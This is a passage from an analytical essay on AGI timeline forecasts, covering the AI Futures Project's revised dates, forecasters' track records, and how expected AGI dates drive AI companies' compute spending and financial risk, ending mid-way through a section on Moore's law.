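The forecast assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, wherever it starts. Going from 15 minutes to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 13 doublings, or about 30 months. An AI that could do only 15-second tasks would need almost six more doublings, which would add less than five months, compared with two years if the doubling time were constant. What AI can do today therefore hardly affects the forecast, and titotal argued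 that the evidence for the assumption was thin.

Some acceleration is plausible. An AI that can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them may need few new skills to go from a one-month project to a two-month one, and METR's doubling time has fallen. This supports faster-than-exponential growth in general, but not the 10% figure on which the date depends. The model gave a median of December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, and in August 2026 he wrote that the later date looked more accurate. The AI Futures Project now acknowledges that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would.

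### How the authors revised their dates

The project has since built a new model around an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company has one when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to forecast it from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They assume that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift will be 2 in August 2026, that the gain will double every five months, and that the Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. The gain would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

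Kokotajlo was struck that the full model gave nearly the same date whether he based it on uplift, revenue or time horizons. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because he guessed the parameters for all three. The project's members also say they may have chosen values that confirmed what they already believed.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
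| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change followed faster growth in time horizons and the success of Anthropic's coding agents, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The medians don't show how much the forecasters differ in confidence. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland gave it the same chance of arriving by October 2070.

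Press reports of these dates often conflict because they mix up the milestones. In October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. But 2027 was the scenario's most likely year, not his median at publication. Nor can 2034 refer to the Automated Coder, which in January he expected in late 2029. By October he had also moved his dates forward twice.

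In November the whole team moved its forecasts sharply earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish team member, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI.

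Their main reason was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. A result with such a low predicted probability is a good reason to change the model, but also to put little trust in the next version. Several simpler methods also pointed to 2027 or 2028, but most of them relied on the same METR report or on other data from Anthropic, so a mistake in those sources would affect them together.

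Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now thinks that some of the acceleration probably came from extra computing power for experiments. He also argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, whereas people who forecast later dates mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step may need data from hospitals, factories and offices that coding cannot supply. This objection applies more strongly to the 35–65% estimate than to the forecast of automated research.

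### How AI 2027 compares with events

The AI 2027 scenario is specific enough that Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, could grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared each measured quantity with the scenario and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the advance would come between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

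The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error. The scenario also had China bringing its AI companies together in mid-2026, but the authors see no sign of this.

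The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that AI research had sped up by only 17% as much as they had predicted, and everything later in the scenario depends on that speed-up. One of the authors replied that revenue, a good sign of usefulness, had since exceeded the prediction. The METR report is stronger evidence against the objection. The authors read it as showing that AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario, though the report covers only one company.

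The forecasters graded themselves openly, but this has limits because they also chose the measures and changed them between rounds. In August they dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which may account for some of the improvement. Still, few other forecasters have published so many predictions that could be proved wrong.

### Where forecasters went wrong

People have been predicting human-level AI for decades. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to those of amateurs, and predictions current in 2012 were similar to ones that had already failed. This is good evidence that expertise in AI did not enable people to predict when AGI would arrive. But the earlier forecasters had no systems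 close to AGI, so their record doesn't show that AGI will always be 20 years away.

Recent forecasters have mostly erred in the other direction. In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. The table combines his comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's figures on time horizons.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
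| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Panel medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
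| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath result agrees with Epoch AI's, but METR's data make the miss on time horizons look less serious. The panel started from a baseline of 1.5 hours on April 20. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of just over three hours. That matched the public's median forecast for the end of the year, but was below the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. The panel badly misjudged how soon the jump would come, but was closer on how long the time horizon would be.

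The median forecast for mathematics was much further off, about 28 years too late. It comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, and the question gave the Millennium Prize Problems as an example. According to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first of them started work, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to check the whole proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

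A median forecast of 2054 still allows for an earlier date, so the error is easier to measure with a probability forecast. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such a result in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

The 2054 date for machines solving major open problems in mathematics also fits poorly with the 2023 survey, in which researchers expected machines to do *every* task by 2047. Those tasks include solving major open problems, since mathematicians do that now, so the expected date should be 2047 or earlier. The two surveys had different respondents, but the mismatch suggests that researchers answer each question by intuition instead of using one consistent forecast.

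Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if each percentage point were equally hard to gain. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can mean that rapid gains are close.

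Forecasters were too cautious about some things, but most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even be too high.

### Company leaders' record

Company leaders made the opposite mistake, but in Todd's comparison their dates were wrong by months rather than decades. Their record on AI Forecast Ledger is worse. By September 2026 the site had settled five predictions and marked all three by company leaders as missed: Musk's date for AI smarter than any human, Amodei's prediction about AI-written code, and Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only hit, gold at the mathematics olympiad, came from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Because the site collects the loudest predictions, its success rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of typical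 ones.

Whether Altman's prediction came true depends heavily on how it is graded. He wrote in January 2025 that the first agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that the agents advertised as personal assistants struggled to find users in 2025. But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Agents had clearly joined one profession, though the economy as a whole had hardly changed. Grading the prediction as "missed" is fair if Altman meant companies in general, but too harsh if changing a few software firms is enough.

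A prediction can also fail because its author confuses a capability with its effect on jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

The next important deadline is early 2027, by which Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this prediction as a testable claim and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date at all, but said that intermediate predictions would have let people judge the company's accuracy before the deadline.

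### Why short-term accuracy does not carry over to AGI

A weather forecaster can test thousands of 70% forecasts against the next day's weather. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have almost no comparable record, because AGI has not yet arrived and can arrive for the first time only once. The failed predictions collected by Armstrong and Sotala show that some early dates were wrong, but no predicted date can be confirmed as right until AGI arrives.

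The shorter-range questions also provide fewer tests than they seem to, because better models raise FrontierMath scores, coding scores, time horizons and revenue together. Someone who always guessed high would have done well on nearly all of these questions since early 2025 without any special insight, but would do badly on all of them in a slowdown.

Even a forecaster who understands these trends perfectly still has to judge how they relate to AGI. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 if benchmarks keep improving fast, and a 5% chance if they do not. At even odds of fast progress, the overall chance is 17.5%. If new results raise the odds of fast progress to 90%, it rises to 27.5%:

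0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%

More good benchmark results could raise the forecaster's probability of AGI to nearly 30%, but no further unless they also change the forecaster's view of whether benchmark progress leads to AGI. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project mainly disagree about a link of this kind, and we can't determine from Todd's scores which of them is right. The scores do show that AI researchers' forecasts of a distant AGI deserve less deference than the researchers' expertise would suggest, since the same community was so wrong about mathematics.

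The measures used to check a forecast can also become unreliable before its target date. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours, below the 24 hours she forecast.

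Sceptics are just as hard to score if they never say what would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted AI solving a Millennium Prize problem as a reason to panic. He complains that people now respond to each such result by naming another feat to wait for.

The AI Futures Project has made its dates harder to test in another way. Since August 2026, they apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This condition separates a technical question from a political one, which is sensible for people who want governments to slow AI down. But if a government or company does slow it down, the forecast for 2027 will go untested, as Amodei's conditional forecast would.

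## How does an expected date become a spending decision?

AI companies have to act on a forecast of AGI each time they order computing power, although nobody can yet check whether the forecast is right. A data centre takes one or two years to build or reserve, so the buyer has to estimate now how much computing power it will need in 2027 or 2028, and how much it will be able to pay for. A company that expects AI to improve quickly and demand to grow with it orders a lot, and the contract still binds it if either expectation is wrong.

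### What a one-year delay costs

Suppose a company has revenue of R a year and expects it to grow g-fold every year. If it orders computing power that will be ready in L years, it is planning for revenue of R × g^L. If the growth comes s years late, revenue in the planned year will be R × g^(L − s), which is the planned amount divided by g^s.

Dario Amodei gave an example in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore, in theory, have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year starting at the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years.

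| What happens after the order | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth in both years | $1,000 billion | 100% |
| 8.9-fold growth in both years | $800 billion | 80% |
| Fivefold growth in both years | $250 billion | 25% |
| Tenfold growth, one year late | $100 billion | 10% |

Amodei said that Anthropic would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion a year, because it would owe $200 billion a year more than it earned. Reaching $800 billion would take 8.9-fold growth, which would be extraordinary.

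The faster a company expects to grow, the more a delay costs it. If growth comes a year late, a company that planned to grow 10% a year still has 91% of the revenue it planned for. A company that planned to triple every year has a third, and one that planned to grow tenfold has a tenth. People who expect AGI soon usually also expect rapid growth, so the beliefs that lead a company to place a large order also make a small error in the date more dangerous.

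Revenue may also arrive years after AGI does. Amodei was 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and his hunch was one to three. He was less sure how long trillions of dollars in revenue would then take to arrive. He thought it could be one or two years and did not rule out five. A company could therefore predict the year of AGI correctly and still go bankrupt because its customers were slow to buy.

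### Why Anthropic did not buy more

Patel suspected that Amodei's caution about data centres contradicted his forecast. If Amodei expected AI as capable as Nobel laureates within a few years, Anthropic should want the largest data centres it could get, since such a system would be worth trillions. If other companies were slow to use it, Anthropic could have it start new companies or do AI research. Patel thought caution made more sense for somebody who expected AGI to take ten years.

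Besides citing the risk of bankruptcy, Amodei said that nobody could supply $10 trillion of compute from mid-2027, because that much does not exist. He also said that research has diminishing returns, because each doubling of compute brings a roughly similar improvement, so every extra dollar buys less. He doubted that a company would gain much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. Patel replied that it would gain much more if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but said the buyer might go bankrupt first.

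He also gave a rough estimate for the industry as a whole, which he said was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and tripling that amount each year. At that rate, it would reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that is $3–4.5 trillion a year. The industry was therefore already building for an early date, though no single company could safely bet everything on one.

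Anthropic plans for weak growth. Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Growth should exceed that scenario about nine times in ten, so the company runs a high risk of having too little compute but a low risk of being unable to pay for it.

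Because a company has to choose in advance how much compute to buy, its profit depends on how much of it customers end up using. In Amodei's simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. The table extends his example to weaker and stronger demand.

| Revenue | Compute that customers use | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
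|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

A profitable year may only mean that a company underestimated demand and ordered too little compute, which leaves it little to train its next model. A company that overestimates demand loses money but has plenty of compute left for research.

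In 2026, demand exceeded Anthropic's plans. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, compared with about $42 billion by the middle of that quarter on the tenfold path that Amodei had refused to plan for.

Unlike the company in his example, Anthropic could buy more compute at short notice, but it spent $5.0 billion doing so, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. Together with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, this turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. The company would have broken even if the short-term compute had been 11% cheaper. Buying too little compute in advance therefore had a real cost, but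 a small one compared with bankruptcy. Anthropic also lost the business of customers who could not get enough capacity and went to a competitor, which the accounts do not show.

The same quarter also supports Amodei's caution. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter, a pace that would produce 4.6-fold growth over a year, slightly below his slower scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period in which Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. A company can therefore miss its revenue plan because a competitor has a better product, even while AI as a whole improves on schedule.

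### The case for building too much

Mark Zuckerberg draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In a September 2025 podcast interview, which Smith (2025) describes in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, he said that if Meta planned for superintelligence in five years and it arrived in three, the company would be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history. Wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, he said, but "the risk is higher on the other side".

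Other leaders have made similar arguments. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a dramatically greater risk for the company than overinvesting. Sam Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that a shortage would also do more harm.

These arguments depend on how the possible gain compares with the possible loss. Suppose a company builds early. It gains G if demand comes early and loses L if it does not. Building pays off on average if p × G exceeds (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability of early demand. The break-even probability is therefore L / (G + L). The figures below are illustrative.

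| Situation | Gain | Loss to the builder | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder bears the whole loss | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Lenders or others bear half of it | 300 | 50 | 14% |
| The builder finds other uses for 60% of the capacity | 300 | 40 | 12% |
| The loss bankrupts a company worth 900 | 300 | 900 | 75% |

Zuckerberg and Amodei could therefore agree on the probability of an early date and still spend very different amounts. Meta's large advertising business would survive a mistake, but Anthropic might not. Zuckerberg's argument could also justify the spending to someone who thinks early superintelligence is unlikely, so Meta's spending is weak evidence that he expects it.

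On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said Meta would build capacity early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence took longer, Meta would limit its losses by using the extra compute to improve its existing services, and in the worst case it would build more slowly until it needed the capacity it already had. He wanted to reassure investors, but the fallback is plausible. Better recommendation systems had led people to spend 5% more time on Facebook that quarter and 10% more on Threads, and Meta earns money from that time. It is less clear that this would still work with several times as much compute, because people have limited time to spend on Facebook.

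Companies can also commit in stages. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said on the same call that Meta was preparing sites so that it could add capacity quickly later. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A company planning a $50 billion data centre could therefore spend about $10 billion on the site, the building and the power supply, and decide on the equipment later. It would lose much less if demand came late, but it might have to wait for chips if demand came early.

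The weakest part of the case for overbuilding is the size of the gain. In Zuckerberg's example superintelligence arrives two years early, but the gain also depends on customers paying for it early, which was Amodei's main worry. Much of the gain may also come at the expense of competitors. If four companies each build enough for half the market, they end up with twice the capacity that customers need, even though each followed the same reasonable argument. A company can also choose how much to build, and the first $100 billion may easily be worth the risk even if the fifth $100 billion is not.

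The argument also applies better to some companies than to others. Alphabet can use spare chips for its search engine and rent them out through its cloud business. OpenAI has no older business of comparable size to fall back on, so its position is closer to Anthropic's than to Alphabet's or Meta's.

### How much the companies are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies are mainly data centres, chips and power supply. Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026) lists the plans that several of them had announced by February 2026. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that they had raised their planned spending by October.

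| Company | Plan for 2026, as of February | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $185 billion | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | Not listed by Ma | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $135 billion | Up to $145 billion |

The October plans add up to as much as $740 billion. Tom's Hardware puts the same four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion. AI accounts for most of the increase, though some of the spending is for other things. Meta's spending in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly double the $19.4 billion it spent a year earlier, Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

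Promised spending is larger still. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of commitments made by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October. The count includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

Anthropic's spending commitments became public when it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares on a stock exchange. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion in October. Other reports gave lower totals because they counted fewer contracts. An amended prospectus of November 10 put them at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes, almost all of it for compute and related infrastructure. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and expects its total payments to reach $451.6 billion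 by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Adding this $900.9 billion to the $3 trillion would count some data centres twice. When Google builds a data centre and rents it to Anthropic, the construction contract appears among Google's commitments and the rent among Anthropic's.

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them use less or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, customers were under contract to pay about $10.8 billion in future, less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in the 12 months from October. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow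 our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It also expects its growth rate to decline.

So far, customers have greatly increased their use. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This is strong evidence that they find the product useful. But the increase was voluntary, and few contracts would stop them from cutting their spending if a competitor offered the same quality for half the price.

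The company is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. This passes some of the risk to customers, who also have to guess how much AI they will need in a few years.

### How much of the spending depends on AGI?

The published totals do not separate spending on today's customers from spending on a future AGI, but one can estimate how much growth the commitments require. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic has to pay an average of about $117 billion a year:

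(451.6 − 70.7) / 3.25 ≈ 117

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio in the period centered on spring 2029, it would need revenue of about $234 billion a year, 3.5 times its annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue would have to grow about 57% a year to reach that level by the middle of the period. That is very fast for a company of this size, but far slower than the twelvefold growth of the past year. It does not require AI that can do everybody's job.

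So the contracts Anthropic has signed depend on AI continuing to improve and sell, not on AGI arriving before 2030. This fits its rule of planning for weak growth. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, though, and Mowshowitz expects it to need them. Competition could also force it to cut prices, a risk it names in its prospectus. It would then have to sell much more computing work to earn the same revenue.

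Anthropic's use of compute looks more like a bet on the future. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The second figure seems too high to be compute alone, given Anthropic's reported ratio of revenue to compute costs. Even allowing for that, roughly three-quarters of its compute spending went into future models.

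Much of that research is also necessary to keep existing customers. As Patel pointed out to Amodei, a company that stopped training new models might make a profit for only a couple of months before competitors overtook it. A business that only wants to keep selling a coding assistant therefore has to pay for the next model, whether or not its leaders believe in AGI. This spending depends on continued progress, and only the part beyond what is needed to keep up with competitors depends on a particular date for AGI.

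Some of the existing demand for cloud companies' capacity depends on a customer's forecast. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has promised three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Google can truthfully tell its shareholders that it is building to meet signed orders, not betting on AGI, but Anthropic can pay for those orders only if its own revenue grows, so part of the bet has moved from Google to Anthropic.

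By a rough calculation, present demand would have to triple to support the industry's spending. If the $740 billion of assets bought in 2026 last five years on average, recovering their cost takes about $148 billion a year. If AI companies spend half their revenue on compute, they need revenue of about $300 billion a year to cover this. The leading AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year in July 2026, and at that year's growth rate they would reach $300 billion in about eight months.

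If the technology companies spend $740 billion every year for five years, however, the AI companies would need about $1.5 trillion a year to cover the cost, or 15 times their July revenue. That figure overstates the revenue needed, because part of the spending supports search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, but it also leaves out any profit for the technology companies. Given both, demand that is already close can justify the 2026 spending. Continuing at that rate until 2030 makes sense only if AI takes over much more of the world's paid work by then, even if it falls short of AGI.

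Meta is the clearest case of an expected date directly driving spending. Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that Meta was building early because superintelligence might come early. In an August 2026 essay, he again defended heavy infrastructure spending, this time arguing that more powerful AI systems require it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026).

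### Who loses if growth slows?

Anthropic has enough cash to survive a disappointing few years. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October, and its stock market listing in November raised about $81 billion more, according to the Associated Press. If its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, it would take in about $288 billion, which is $163 billion less than it owes for compute and infrastructure over that period. Its $212 billion in cash would cover the gap and leave about $49 billion for more than four years of salaries and other costs. If revenue instead fell by half and stayed there, the gap would be $308 billion, and Anthropic could not pay without new money or easier terms.

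Anthropic could cancel some of its contracts. Tully counted seven large agreements worth $630 billion and found that the company could not cancel about 70% of them by value, or $441 billion.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at a price that valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, or 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much only because they expect revenue to grow many times over. If revenue only doubled and then levelled off, the shares would be worth far less, even though Anthropic could pay its bills for years.

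Meta's shareholders are already giving up cash. The Next Web reports that the building boom has pushed both Meta and Alphabet into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more than their businesses bring in. Meta also plans to raise money by selling a new class of non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). This would protect Zuckerberg's control. The buyers would share in any loss from building too early but would have no vote on how much to build.

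Suppose a company builds a $100 billion data centre with $50 billion of its own money and a $50 billion loan that gives the lender a claim only on the data centre. If the data centre proves worthless, the company and the lender lose $50 billion each. In the illustration above, having others bear half the loss lowered the break-even probability from 25% to 14%. The company will therefore build in some cases where it would have held back if it had to risk only its own money. A careful lender charges more interest for this risk, but that removes the advantage only if the lender judges the chance of failure correctly.

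Some of Anthropic's lenders are also its suppliers. Anthropic has begun to equip its own data centres in buildings that partners run, so it has to pay for the chips itself. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the chip designer Broadcom could provide $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. A supplier that lends its customer the money to buy its products can record a sale today, but it still bears the risk that the customer will be unable to pay.

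Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. If Anthropic failed, Google could be left with empty data centres, an unpaid loan and worthless shares all at once. The contracts offer some protection because Anthropic has to pay for capacity it does not use. But as Sean notes, it pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so they have to build first. A guaranteed minimum payment also protects suppliers only to the extent that the customer can pay it.

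Google and Amazon could absorb such a loss and put the chips to other uses. This would be harder for smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda, specialist cloud companies that also rent to Anthropic and have no search engine or online shop to support them. They would be looking for new customers when other owners of AI chips were doing the same, and rents would probably be falling. Electricity customers and taxpayers may also bear part of the cost where they have helped to pay for power lines or subsidies.

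Central banks worry mainly about how such losses would spread. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased and that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. It named disappointing AI progress and bottlenecks in power or data as possible triggers. The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2025 listed a change of mood about AI among the risks its market contacts had raised.

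The Bank of England added a warning about debt in its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025. It cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as loans. Debt matters more to a central bank than share prices do because defaults may lead banks and funds to cut their lending to businesses that have nothing to do with AI, while most of the loss from falling shares stays with shareholders. These warnings came before the four largest spenders planned to raise their capital expenditure by about 80% in one year.

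## Do promises of AGI help to make themselves come true?

AI companies raise money by forecasting AGI, then spend it on chips and researchers that could bring AGI closer. This is an example of reflexivity, in which a forecast changes the behaviour that decides whether it comes true. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic forecasts may speed up AI development by attracting funding and talent, while pessimistic ones may slow it down.

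### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists had studied this process in other technologies long before the current AI boom. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that many ventures in science and technology depend on promises to keep going, especially before there is a product to sell, when investors have to keep paying for something whose value nobody has demonstrated. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject. Harro van Lente, a co-author, had earlier described how a promise turns into a requirement. Once enough people accept that a technology is possible and desirable, companies and governments treat it as something they have to deliver.

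Most of these expectations do not come from formal forecasts. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* points out that people in science and technology also anticipate the future in many informal ways. Investors may pay more attention to a chief executive's remark on a podcast than to a formal forecast such as a survey of an expert panel.

With AGI, the process has gone roughly as follows:

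1. A company says that AGI is near, and investors and researchers join it. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, in what Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls the largest funding round ever by a private technology startup.
2. Rivals spend more so that they will not be left behind. Zuckerberg defended Meta's spending on these grounds.
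3. Suppliers build data centres and chip factories to meet the orders, and some of them lend their customers money.
4. The companies then need the growth they forecast. Anthropic's prospectus says it must expand revenue rapidly to pay for the compute it has ordered.

A promise can speed up AGI and still be wrong about the date. Suppose AGI takes 100 units of research, and companies do 10 units a year if investors expect it in ten years, but 20 a year if investors expect it in five. Whichever forecast investors believe would come true. If AGI actually takes 400 units, believing the five-year forecast shortens the wait from 40 years to 20, but the forecast is still wrong by 15 years. If AGI depends on an idea that more money cannot produce sooner, the forecast does not affect when AGI arrives.

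Money and rivalry have not always been enough to make promises about AI come true. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The US government spent $1 billion on it, hoping for new military capabilities and fearing that Japan would dominate AI. The programme did not achieve its goals.

Forecasts can also make themselves less likely to come true. A frightening forecast may lead governments to restrict AI development. If companies build too much because of an overconfident forecast, investors who lose money may refuse to fund the next attempt, even if it is more likely to succeed.

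### Moore's law as an industry schedule

The best-known forecast that helped to fulfil itself is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

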